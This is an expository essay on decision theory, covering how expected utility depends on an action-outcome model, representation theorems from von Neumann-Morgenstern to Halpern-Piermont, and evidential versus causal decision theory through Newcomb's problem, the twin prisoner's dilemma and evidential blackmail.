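# Action counterfactuals and the action-outcome model that expected utility requires

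## The expected utility rule and the model it takes as input

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use expected utility theory as an account of how to choose when one is unsure what one's actions will lead to. Under this theory, an agent should take the action with the best average result, weighting each possible result by its probability under that action. To calculate these averages, the agent has to know how good each result would be and how probable it would be under every available action, including the ones the agent ends up rejecting. A claim about what would happen if the agent took a given action, whether or not it does, is an action counterfactual. There are several rival accounts of where such claims should come from, and all of them run into difficulty when the agent is part of the world it is reasoning about.

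In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. Its options are the actions it considers available in the decision. An outcome is a way things might turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers it to the others. Probability usually means a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The conditional probability of E given F, written P(E | F), is P(E and F) divided by P(F), and is undefined when P(F) is zero.

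In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an option A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summing over all outcomes o,

where U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent takes A. The agent should take the option with the highest total, or any one of them if several tie.

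The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it, which has utility 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it, she either gets wet (utility 0) or walks dry and unburdened (utility 10). Taking it has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. This result depends on more than the order of the utilities. If they were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the three outcomes would rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

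The agent's action-outcome model is the whole collection of P_A, one probability distribution over outcomes for each option. In the umbrella case, the forecast's 0.6 probability of rain goes into the calculation for both options only because carrying an umbrella has no bearing on the weather, and the figure 0.6 does not contain that information. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz requires the states of the world in any adequate decision table to be independent of the acts. Somebody has to judge whether they are, and in what sense of "independent".

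Beliefs about how the world is, together with utilities, do not determine what each action would lead to. A citizen thinking of staying home on election day may know how close the race is, how many people reason much as she does, and exactly how much she wants her candidate to win. This doesn't settle whether, when she works out what would follow from staying home, she should subtract one vote or the votes of everyone who thinks like her. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* uses this case to show where decision theories differ. Nearly all of them accept expected utility, but they disagree about how to calculate the probability of an outcome given an action.

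*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent that has a model of the world, M. For each action, the agent alters M to produce a hypothetical model of what would happen if it took that action, and calculates the action's expected utility from the result. An agent about to take the lift can build a model in which it takes the stairs without believing that it will take them. It constructs this model from things it does believe, uses it to compare the actions, and then discards it. The expected utility formula specifies how to evaluate these hypothetical models, but not how to construct them.

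Artificial intelligence textbooks tend to start after this step. The University of Oslo's *Making Simple Decisions*, lecture slides on a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, gives the same quantity as P(RESULT(a) = s′ | a, e), the probability of ending up in state s′ as a result of doing a, given evidence e. The slides list knowledge of this probability among the things an agent needs, along with its utilities.

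### What it takes for the model to be well-defined

The agent needs a definite list of mutually exclusive options that together cover everything it might do. "Take the ramp" is too coarse an entry if going up slowly and going up at full speed tend to have different outcomes. P_ramp is then not well defined until someone specifies how likely each speed is or splits the entry in two.

Each option on the list needs a full distribution, with probabilities that add up to one. Utilities have no natural zero, so adding the same constant to all of them should not change the recommendation. Adding 100 to every utility raises EU(A) by 100 times the sum of the probabilities in P_A. If that sum is one for every option, every expected utility rises by 100 and the ranking stays the same. If the ramp's probabilities add up to only 0.9, the ramp gains 90 while the other options gain 100, so the recommendation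 depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) imposes very little beyond this. Supposing A must turn the agent's probability function P into another probability function, P_A, in which A has probability one. (He sets aside, as a technical complication, options that already have probability zero.) The requirement is awkward because it covers the options the agent rejects as well as the one it chooses. Since the agent takes only one option on any given occasion, nothing it observes on that occasion can directly confirm or refute its distributions for the others.

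A model can satisfy both conditions and still be worthless. For example, a model could assign certain failure to every option except the first, and the expected utility rule would then pick the first option if it had any chance of success. The agent therefore also needs a principled way to derive P_A from what it knows. Elga calls this a supposition function and shows that a wide range of decision theories differ only in which one they use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) sets P_A(o) equal to the conditional probability P(o | A). Causal decision theory (CDT) is a family of rules that let an outcome's probability depend on the option only to the extent that the dependence is causal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains.

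### The robot, the ramp and the lift

Two models built from the same facts can differ widely, as a small example shows. A robot has to bring a cart to the upper storey of a warehouse, by a ramp or by a lift. Only the cart's arrival matters, so success has utility 1, failure has utility 0, and the expected utility of an option is its probability of success. The floor is dry on half of days and wet on the rest, and the robot cannot see which. It has the log of a human operator who used to do the job and could see the floor. He took the ramp on 90% of dry days and 10% of wet ones, perhaps because the ramp is quicker when it is safe. On a dry floor, the ramp succeeds with probability 0.9 and the lift with probability 0.95. On a wet floor, the probabilities are 0.3 for the ramp and 0.7 for the lift.

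Over 2,000 typical days the operator's record would look like this:

| Floor | Days by ramp | Successes | Days by lift | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 900 | 810 | 100 | 95 |
| Wet | 100 | 30 | 900 | 630 |
| All days | 1,000 | 840 | 1,000 | 725 |

One way to build the robot's model is to read the success rates off the bottom row. That gives 0.84 for the ramp and 0.725 for the lift, and the expected utility rule picks the ramp.

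The other way is to ask what would happen if the robot chose each option. Whichever it picks, the floor will be dry with probability one half. The ramp would succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the lift with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.825, so the rule now picks the lift.

Both models have the same two options and probabilities that add up to one. They differ only in how someone obtained them. A robot using the first model would predict success on 84% of days but succeed on only 60%, which is worse than the roughly 71% it would get by tossing a coin between ramp and lift. The lift is the better choice on both dry and wet days, but the ramp looks better in the totals because the operator used it mostly on the easy days. This pattern is called Simpson's paradox, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* stresses that an association in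 a whole population can run the other way in every part of it without any error in the arithmetic.

Machine learning researchers meet the same situation when they train a system on recordings of an expert. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a general form of it, in which the expert sees and acts on a variable that the learner does not observe, either because the logging was imperfect or because the expert knew more.

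A longer log would not help the robot if the log has no column for the floor. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that two environments can produce the same observations and yet differ in what an action would do. In a second warehouse, for example, the floor might make no difference, the operator might toss a coin, and the ramp might succeed 84% of the time and the lift 72.5%. Its log would have the same statistics as the first warehouse's bottom row, but the ramp would be the better choice there. If the robot has only the log and takes the ramp with probability p, its expected success rate falls short of the best choice by 0.225p in the first building and 0.115(1 − p) in the second. The worst-case shortfall is smallest when p is about 0.34, and it is then about 0.076 in either building. The robot would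 do better to try the ramp for a few weeks, since the ramp would succeed 60% of the time in the first building and 84% in the second. Yu constructs a similar pair of cases in which a single informative trial removes the loss.

Yu's theorem also covers a simpler failure, which occurs without a hidden variable when nobody has taken one of the actions. If the warehouse also has a goods hoist that the operator never used, the log is compatible with both a working hoist and a broken one.

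Logged success rates equal the effects of actions under three conditions, which Yu takes from the statistics of causal inference. The recorded outcome of an action must be the one that action would produce. Every action under consideration must have had some chance of being taken in each recorded situation. Among cases with the same recorded situation, the choice of action must give no further information about how the various actions would turn out. The operator's log fails the third condition because his choice of the ramp was a sign of a dry floor.

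The example shows how much depends on the input to the rule. It does not refute EDT, even though the first model consists of conditional probabilities and EDT uses conditional probabilities. An evidentialist robot would reject that model as firmly as a causalist one, because 0.84 is the probability of success given that *the operator* took the ramp, and EDT requires the robot's probability of success given that *the robot* takes it. The robot cannot see the floor. If it knows that nothing else links its choice to the floor, its choosing the ramp is no evidence of a dry day. P(dry | the robot takes the ramp) then stays at one half, and the conditional probabilities of success are 0.6 and 0.825.

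The evidential and causal calculations would agree here whatever the numbers. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, they coincide whenever the agent's action causes every correlation between it and the rest of the world. EDT and CDT can therefore disagree only when the agent's choice is evidence about something it does not influence. The evidentialist also doesn't need a separate notion of cause to get this case right. The LessWrong post *what is causality to an evidential decision theorist* treats statistical relationships as all there is to causality, at least for making decisions.

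### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

So far, the robot's designers have been able to describe the warehouse as a table with an empty slot for the action, put "ramp" or "lift" into the slot and read off a probability. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call agents "dualistic" when they stand apart from their environment in this way and interact with it only through fixed channels of input and output. Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses that lead to the best result. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. The formal model of such an agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate and picks the action with the highest expected reward across them. No computer could run AIXI itself,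 so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

Emmy, the other character in Demski and Garrabrant, is an embedded agent, a physical part of the environment she models and acts on. She has no function that returns an outcome for each action, only a world with a single course of events, and the one action she takes is a fact about that world. If the warehouse robot is in her position, a complete description of the building includes the robot's circuits and program. If the program is also deterministic, the description already implies which action the robot takes, say the lift. To fill in P_ramp, someone must decide what the same building would be like if the program had returned the ramp instead, and which other facts would change along with it. The state of the floor presumably would not change, but the behaviour of a second robot running the same program one storey up might. And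 if the robot has worked out from its own program that it will take the lift, then P(ramp) is zero, and the conditional probability of success given the ramp is zero divided by zero.

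## What the standard theorems assume about actions

Philosophers and economists usually defend the expected utility rule with a representation theorem. Such a theorem starts from axioms about preference, for example that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It shows that, for any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms, there are probabilities and utilities such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The classic theorems don't determine what P_ramp should be for a robot that is going to take the lift, because they either take the link from action to outcome as given or leave open how to interpret it.

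It is easy to get this link wrong. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his textbook, Schwarz discusses a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She wants to pass, and she also wants to have fun, which studying rules out. Let a pass with fun have utility 10, a pass without fun 8, a fail with fun 2 and a fail without fun 0. She draws up a table with the exam result as the state of the world:

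| | Will pass | Will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 0 |
| Don't study | 10 | 2 |

Not studying is better by 2 in both columns, so decision theorists say that it dominates studying. But the student still needs to consider how likely she is to pass, because comparing the options within each column ignores the effect of her choice on which column she ends up in. Suppose her probability of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Studying then has expected utility 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2, and not studying has 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6.

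### Lotteries with given probabilities

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem takes probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.2, as given. The agent has preferences among lotteries, which are lists of prizes with a probability for each. It must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must be transitive. If it prefers p to q, it must also prefer a mixture of p and any third lottery r to the same mixture of q and r. If it ranks q between p and r, some mixtures of p and r must be better than q and others worse. Given these axioms, the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, and its utility function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit.

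To apply the construction to the student, we set the utility of her worst outcome at 0 and her best at 10. A utility of 8 for passing without fun means that she is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. Likewise, she is indifferent between failing with fun and a gamble with a 20% chance of the best outcome and an 80% chance of the worst. Substituting these gambles for the outcomes gives studying a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance of the best outcome and not studying a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36% chance. She prefers the larger chance, so she studies.

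The theorem derives utilities from preferences among lotteries, and those lotteries already include P_A. So someone must first decide that studying, for example, is the lottery with a 0.9 chance of a pass. The warehouse robot could satisfy every axiom whether it treated the ramp as an 84% chance of success, the operator's rate, or as a 60% chance, its own rate.

### Savage's acts and states

The statistician Leonard Savage wanted to derive the probabilities from preferences as well. He separates states of the world, which have probabilities, from outcomes, which have utilities. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,

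P_A(o) = Σ P(s) × f_{A,s}(o), summing over all states s,

where f_{A,s}(o) is 1 if act A leads to outcome o in state s, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a state is the same for every act, so the states have to be independent of the acts. The student can repair her table by choosing different states:

| | Pass only if I study (0.7) | Pass either way (0.2) | Fail either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
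| Study | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Don't study | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Neither option dominates any more. Studying again has an expected utility of 7.2, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.6.

The column headings are now counterfactual facts. Each one specifies what would happen if she studied and what would happen if she didn't. To put 0.7 on the first column, she needs a view about what studying would do for her, and adding the first two columns simply gives back the 0.9 she started with. Savage's framework is a convenient way to write down an action-outcome model, but she has to supply the model when she chooses the states. (Causal decision theorists call a complete set of such facts a dependency hypothesis.)

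The repair also leaves open what "independent" means. Schwarz distinguishes logical, probabilistic and causal independence. "Will pass" is logically independent of studying, because all four combinations are possible, but it is neither probabilistically nor causally independent of it. The repaired states are causally independent of studying as long as her decision has no influence on which of them she is in, but they may not be probabilistically independent of it. If well-prepared students are also the ones who tend to study, her deciding to study is evidence for "pass either way". According to Schwarz, requiring probabilistic independence leads to evidential decision theory, and requiring causal independence leads to causal decision theory. Savage's axioms are about preferences among functions, so they do not settle which kind of independence the student should require.

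From preferences alone, Savage derives exactly one probability function and a utility function that is again unique up to the choice of zero and unit. But his theorem requires the agent to have preferences over a very large range of acts. These must include, for every outcome, a constant act that produces it in all states. They must also include, for any two acts and any event, a mixed act that has the results of one if the event occurs and the results of the other if it doesn't. With three states and four outcomes, there are 4³ = 64 functions from states to outcomes, and the student can choose only two of them. One of the other 62 produces a pass with fun in every state, including the state in which she fails whether or not she studies. R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes raised this kind of objection in 1965. The encyclopedia's example is an act that brings total bliss to everyone even in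 states where a meteor has wiped out humanity.

These imaginary acts are essential to the proof, because Savage defines probability through them. The student considers "pass only if I study" more likely than "pass either way" if she would rather win a prize in the first state than the same prize in the second. But if she studied and passed, nobody could settle such a bet, because the two states differ only in how she would have done without studying.

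Sometimes there may be no such fact. The encyclopedia describes someone who turns down a bet on a coin toss, after which nobody tosses the coin. It seems wrong to say that the coin would have landed heads, and equally wrong to say that it would have landed tails. Several philosophers, including David Lewis, therefore let f_{A,s} be a probability between 0 and 1. This helps with the coin, but we still have to specify the probability for an act that nobody performs.

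Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction*, points out a further gap in Savage's theorem. Its probabilities apply only to sets of states, and "I will pass" is not a set of states, since the state "pass only if I study" is compatible with both passing and failing. So the theorem gives the student no probability that she will pass or that she will study. Elliott argues that every theorem that treats acts as functions from states to outcomes has the same gap.

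### Jeffrey and Bolker's propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the imaginary acts by giving up the separation between acts, states and outcomes. He relied on a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved in 1966. In their framework there are only propositions, and every proposition that matters has both a probability and a utility. "I study" is one of them. Jeffrey interprets its utility as news value, meaning how glad the agent would be to learn that it was true. The utility of an act A is then a weighted average over any set of mutually exclusive possibilities S that together cover every case:

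U(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S).

The student can therefore keep her original table and use different probabilities in each row. The link from action to outcome is P(o | A), which her probability function already determines as long as A has probability above zero. But the axioms do not imply that P(o | A) describes what A would bring about.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey's and Savage's calculations agree if learning that the agent does A does not change the probability of any state, and if f_{A,s}(o) equals P(o | A and s). The probability calculus gives P(o | A) = Σ P(s | A) × P(o | A and s), and under these conditions the right-hand side becomes Savage's formula, Σ P(s) × f_{A,s}(o).

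Bolker's theorem also leaves the probabilities less tightly fixed. Shift the utilities so that their overall average is zero. For a range of numbers λ, one can then replace every P(x) by P(x)(1 + λU(x)) and every U(x) by U(x)(1 + λ)/(1 + λU(x)) without changing a single preference. Suppose the student thinks she is as likely to study as not. Her average utility is 5.4, so the shifted utilities are the original ones minus 5.4. With λ = −0.2, the transformation has the following effect:

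| | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study and pass | 0.45 | 2.6 | 0.216 | 4.33 |
| Study and fail | 0.05 | −5.4 | 0.104 | −2.08 |
| Don't study and pass | 0.10 | 4.6 | 0.008 | 46 |
| Don't study and fail | 0.40 | −3.4 | 0.672 | −1.62 |

The student on the right gives herself a 68% chance of passing if she studies and about a 1% chance if she doesn't, compared with 90% and 20% for the student on the left. She also places a very high value on passing without studying, which offsets the lower probabilities. Both students prefer studying, and they rank all other propositions built from these four rows the same way. Preferences of this kind therefore don't determine the action-outcome model, even if we accept that the model consists of conditional probabilities.

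In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), the philosopher James Joyce removes this freedom by giving the agent, besides preferences, a separate relation of finding one proposition more likely than another, with its own axioms. The probabilities are then unique. He also proves a more general theorem about probabilities under a supposition. It leads to evidential decision theory if supposing A means accepting that A is true, and to causal decision theory if it means imagining that one brings A about. The formalism then includes P_A explicitly, but the theorist still has to choose the kind of supposition.

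Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, argues that Savage's and Jeffrey's theories are parts of a single theory and apply to different objects. He lets agents have preferences about conditionals, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip is off", as well as plain propositions. A Savage act is then a bundle of conditionals, one for each state, and Bradley weights their values by the probabilities of the states. For a plain proposition, he follows Jeffrey and weights the values of the ways it could be true by their probabilities conditional on the proposition. I think the disagreement remains, but as a question about whether to treat "study" as a bundle or a proposition. The two treatments give different results whenever studying is evidence about the state.

 

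### Money pumps and what the trader knows

Another defence of expected utility is that agents who violate the axioms can end up worse off through their own choices. This defence is popular in AI alignment, where Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses it to explain why one might expect advanced AI systems to act as if they had utility functions. The simplest case is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Why MEU?*, another chapter of his textbook, Schwarz starts this agent off with C and offers to charge it a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. The agent accepts each time and ends up with C again, three pence poorer.

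As Schwarz explains, this version fails if the agent can foresee the later offers. At the last offer it would swap A for C, so accepting A at the middle offer means ending up with C and three pence poorer. The agent would rather keep B, so it pays one penny for B at the first offer and stops there, with something it prefers to C. A different sequence does exploit the agent. It starts with A and can pay a penny to keep A and leave. If it doesn't pay, it can swap A for B, and if it declines that, it can swap A for C. At the last step it would take C, so at the middle step it would take B to avoid C. At the first step, staying in therefore means getting B, so it pays the penny. It could have kept A for free by declining every offer.

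Written out, the argument has these premises:

1. The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, strongly enough to pay a penny for the thing it prefers.
2. At each step it chooses the option whose result it prefers.
3. It knows what each trade leads to, including which offers will follow and how it will respond to them.
4. By its own standards, having A is better than having A and a penny less.
5. A rational agent with this knowledge does not choose a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another plan open to it.

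It follows that a rational agent doesn't have these preferences. Schwarz reports that similar arguments work against almost all violations of the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms. By their theorem, an agent that satisfies the axioms has a utility function.

The third premise is an action-outcome model. Schwarz explicitly assumes that the agent is fully informed about the sequence of choices and knows its own preferences. The agent pays at the first step because of what would happen if it didn't, which depends on two later choices that it never gets to make. The argument uses action counterfactuals to show that preferences should be coherent, so it can't also be their source.

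Without the third premise, losing money is not a sign of incoherent preferences. Suppose a trader consistently prefers A to B and B to C. She holds B and pays a penny to swap it, believing she will get A, but she gets C. She then pays another penny to get B back. She now holds B again and has lost two pennies because she was wrong about what a trade would lead to. Someone who saw only the trades could not distinguish her from an agent with circular preferences.

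Arbital extends the argument to uncertain trades by offering the agent a coin toss in exchange for one apple. The agent gets an orange on heads and three plums on tails. If an orange is worth two apples and a plum half an apple, the toss is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, so the agent should accept. This calculation assumes that handing over the apple leads to a fair toss and the promised fruit. An agent that wrongly expected to get nothing in return could refuse and still be coherent.

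There is also a dispute about whether an agent that behaves as if it had certain probabilities and utilities really has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same preferences also fit an agent who has incoherent degrees of belief and doesn't maximise expected utility. Arbital likewise claims only that a coherent agent can be viewed as having consistent values, and leaves open whether it has any probabilities or utilities in its head. For the third premise, this means that coherent trading alone does not show which model of its trades an agent uses, if any.

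### Axioms for interventions and potential outcomes

Some recent theorems include the link from action to outcome in their axioms. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) try to recover an agent's causal beliefs from its preferences. They describe the world with variables and equations, where each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. An intervention, written do(A), replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value. The agent ranks interventions, including conditional ones of the form "if this is the case, do A, otherwise do B".

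For the student, the exogenous variable could be which column of the repaired table she is in. To find out what she thinks studying does in a given column, we can compare do(study) with do(study, pass), which makes her study and also sets her result to a pass. If she is indifferent between them, she must think that studying already leads to a pass in that column. In the "fail either way" column, she would prefer do(study, pass). Enough of these comparisons reveal the whole equation for her exam result.

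Halpern and Piermont use five axioms. One, taken from earlier work, makes the preferences additive enough to have an expected utility form. The other four require that the agent has no doubts about the equations, that every variable takes some value after any intervention, that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, and that no variable influences itself through a chain of others. They prove that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the agent ranks interventions by expected utility, for some causal model, probability distribution over the exogenous variables and utility function. Each intervention is then a function from exogenous values to outcomes, which is how Savage defined an act.

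So the functions that Savage had to assume are derived here from the agent's preferences. The model is not always unique. A student who didn't care about passing would be indifferent between do(study), do(study, pass) and do(study, fail), so we couldn't infer from her preferences what studying does. Halpern and Piermont show that the model is unique exactly when every such comparison singles out one value. Their result also requires the agent to have preferences about interventions that nobody can carry out, such as setting an exam result directly, and it assumes from the start that the agent's actions are interventions. This last assumption needs a separate defence for an embedded agent, whose actions have causes inside the world it is modelling.

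In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) consider agents who care about what would have happened had they chosen differently. A doctor may think that killing a patient with a new drug is worse than withholding the drug from a patient it would have saved. Her utility then depends on the outcomes both with and without the drug, although only one of them occurs. Critics have argued that such preferences violate the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms. Koch and colleagues reply that the violations arise only if one describes the preferences in terms of actual outcomes alone. If each prize includes the decision and the outcomes of all the options, the original theorem applies without change.

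They also identify the extra axiom that leads back to ordinary expected utility. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two prospects with the same action, background facts and probabilities for that action's outcome, even if they differ in what the other actions would have led to. Ordinary expected utility therefore assumes that unrealised outcomes don't matter in themselves. The agent needs to know what each option would lead to, but not how the outcomes of different options are correlated.

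In the exam, for example, if the pass probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, a fourth state, "pass only if I don't study", can have any probability up to 0.1. If it is 0.1, the other three states have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and the expected utilities are still 7.2 and 3.6. The student can therefore assign the probabilities in her repaired table in many ways without changing her decision.

This is no longer true once utilities depend on unrealised outcomes. Koch and colleagues describe a judge who can release people before trial or impose bail. Five sixths of them would commit no new offence if released, and six sevenths would commit none under bail. The judge assigns a utility of 1 to releasing someone whom bail would have pushed into a new offence, and 0.5 to imposing bail on someone it keeps from offending. If the two potential outcomes are independent, release has an expected utility of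 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and bail has 0.5 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42, so the judge should release. If bail never pushes anyone into offending, release has an expected utility of 0 and bail has 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, so the judge should impose bail. Court records can't show which case holds, because each person is either released or bailed, so nobody observes both outcomes.

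## Treating the action as evidence

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), P_A(o) is P(o | A). To evaluate the ramp, the agent supposes it has learned that it takes the ramp, updates its probabilities as it would on any other news, and averages the utilities using the updated probabilities. EDT thus uses Jeffrey's formula as advice about what to do. Jeffrey used it this way because he thought that preferring something as an act comes to the same as preferring it as news, since "you make the news" (quoted in Gallow, *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*).

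EDT's main attraction is that it requires only the agent's probability function. Causation has no definition as clean as that of conditional probability, and *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* notes that Bertrand Russell wanted philosophers to stop using the word "cause". The same chapter adds that under EDT, agents should choose the act they find most desirable, because EDT ranks acts by their utility in Jeffrey's sense. Opponents of EDT have to hold that rational agents sometimes knowingly reject the act they find most desirable.

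The data are also easier to get. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), one can estimate the conditional probabilities without an experiment by recording what similar agents saw, what they did and how well they fared when facing the same decision. These estimates can mislead if the agents aren't similar enough. The warehouse operator's log misled the robot because the operator could see the floor and the robot couldn't.

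### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if the prediction was one-boxing.

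If utility is proportional to money, EDT values the options as follows:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So EDT recommends one-boxing, and it would do so for any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. A causal decision theorist uses the same p for both options, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

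*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* strengthens the case for two-boxing with an imagined friend who knows what is in the opaque box and wants the agent to leave with as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent can work out this advice without hearing it, yet EDT recommends going against it.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that nearly everyone who one-boxed left with a million dollars, while most two-boxers left with a thousand. Defenders of two-boxing reply that people in business class are also richer than people in economy, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, the one-boxers were lucky in the boxes they got, and each would have had $1,000 more by taking both.

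EDT also has the odd consequence that an agent may pay to avoid information. Suppose the predictor will reveal the contents of the opaque box before the choice unless the agent pays to prevent it. An evidentialist who sees the contents will take both boxes whatever they are, because taking the transparent box then adds $1,000 and gives no new evidence about the opaque one. A predictor who foresees this will usually have left the opaque box empty. The expected payoff is therefore about $11,000 if she doesn't pay, and $990,000 minus the fee if she pays and then one-boxes, so she would pay up to $979,000 to stay ignorant. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think this is less embarrassing for EDT than it sounds, because the fee stops the agent's later self from making a choice that she now considers a mistake.

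### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The evidential answer has more intuitive support when the predictor is a copy of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe two identical deterministic programs that each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each knows that the other is identical. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the program choosing the row:

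| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other program cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so defecting is better by 1. But the programs can't choose differently, so each is certain that the other's action matches its own. Its payoff is therefore 2 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting, and EDT recommends cooperation.

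David Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the other player's cooperation taking the place of the million dollars. The advantage of defecting comes from comparing the two cells in each column, one of which describes something that cannot happen.

Soares and Fallenstein show the appeal of cooperation by asking what a programmer should do. If she can change one of the programs after the copying, she should make it defect, because this won't change what the other does. If she is writing the program that both players will run, she should make it cooperate.

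The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If the other player matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, cooperating has an evidential value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, the two values are equal when the other player matches 75% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could end up in such a dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict it most of the time.

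### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein do not endorse EDT, however, and they constructed a case in which it does badly. An AI system trades on the stock market. It assigns a probability of 0.4% to a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the system's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. She proceeds as follows:

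1. She finds out whether there is a scandal.
2. She predicts whether the system would pay her $100 million on receiving a certain message.
3. She sends the message if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and the system would refuse. Otherwise she sends nothing.
4. The message explains this rule and asks for the $100 million, without revealing which of the two cases holds.

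There are four possibilities:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| System that would pay | Message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million |
| System that would refuse | No message, loses nothing | Message, loses $150 million |

A system that would pay has an expected loss of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. A system that would refuse has an expected loss of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. Both suffer the scandal equally often, so the researcher can expect to collect the $99.6 million difference from the system that would pay.

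Suppose the message arrives and the system applies EDT. Conditional on receiving the message and paying, there is no scandal and the system loses $100 million. Conditional on receiving the message and refusing, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. The researcher can predict this, so she sends the message whenever there is no scandal, which is almost always.

Before the message arrives, the same theory recommends the opposite, because being a system that would pay indicates a loss of $100.2 million and being one that would refuse indicates a loss of $0.6 million. An evidentialist that could commit in advance would therefore commit to refusing.

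### Managing the news

Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". As Gallow describes the complaint, EDT favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. Paying the researcher fits this description. It costs $100 million, does nothing about any scandal, and gives the system only the assurance that there isn't one.

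Isaacs and Levinstein trace the complaint to one term in the calculation. Let K be the facts that the act cannot influence, such as the contents of the opaque box. EDT weights each possible K by P(K | A), its probability given the act, while causal decision theorists weight it by P(K). An evidentialist can defend using P(K | A) by saying that she wants to know how well she will do if she performs A, so she should consider only worlds in which she performs it.

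Another evidentialist response is that the troublesome correlations disappear once the agent knows enough about herself. Ellery Eells developed this reply, known as the tickle defence, in the early 1980s. The usual illustration is a fictional world in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns smoking a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given that the agent smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. The evidential value of smoking is then 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of not smoking is 0.2 × (−10) = −2. EDT therefore seems to require her to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence of the gene, even though her choice doesn't affect whether she has it.

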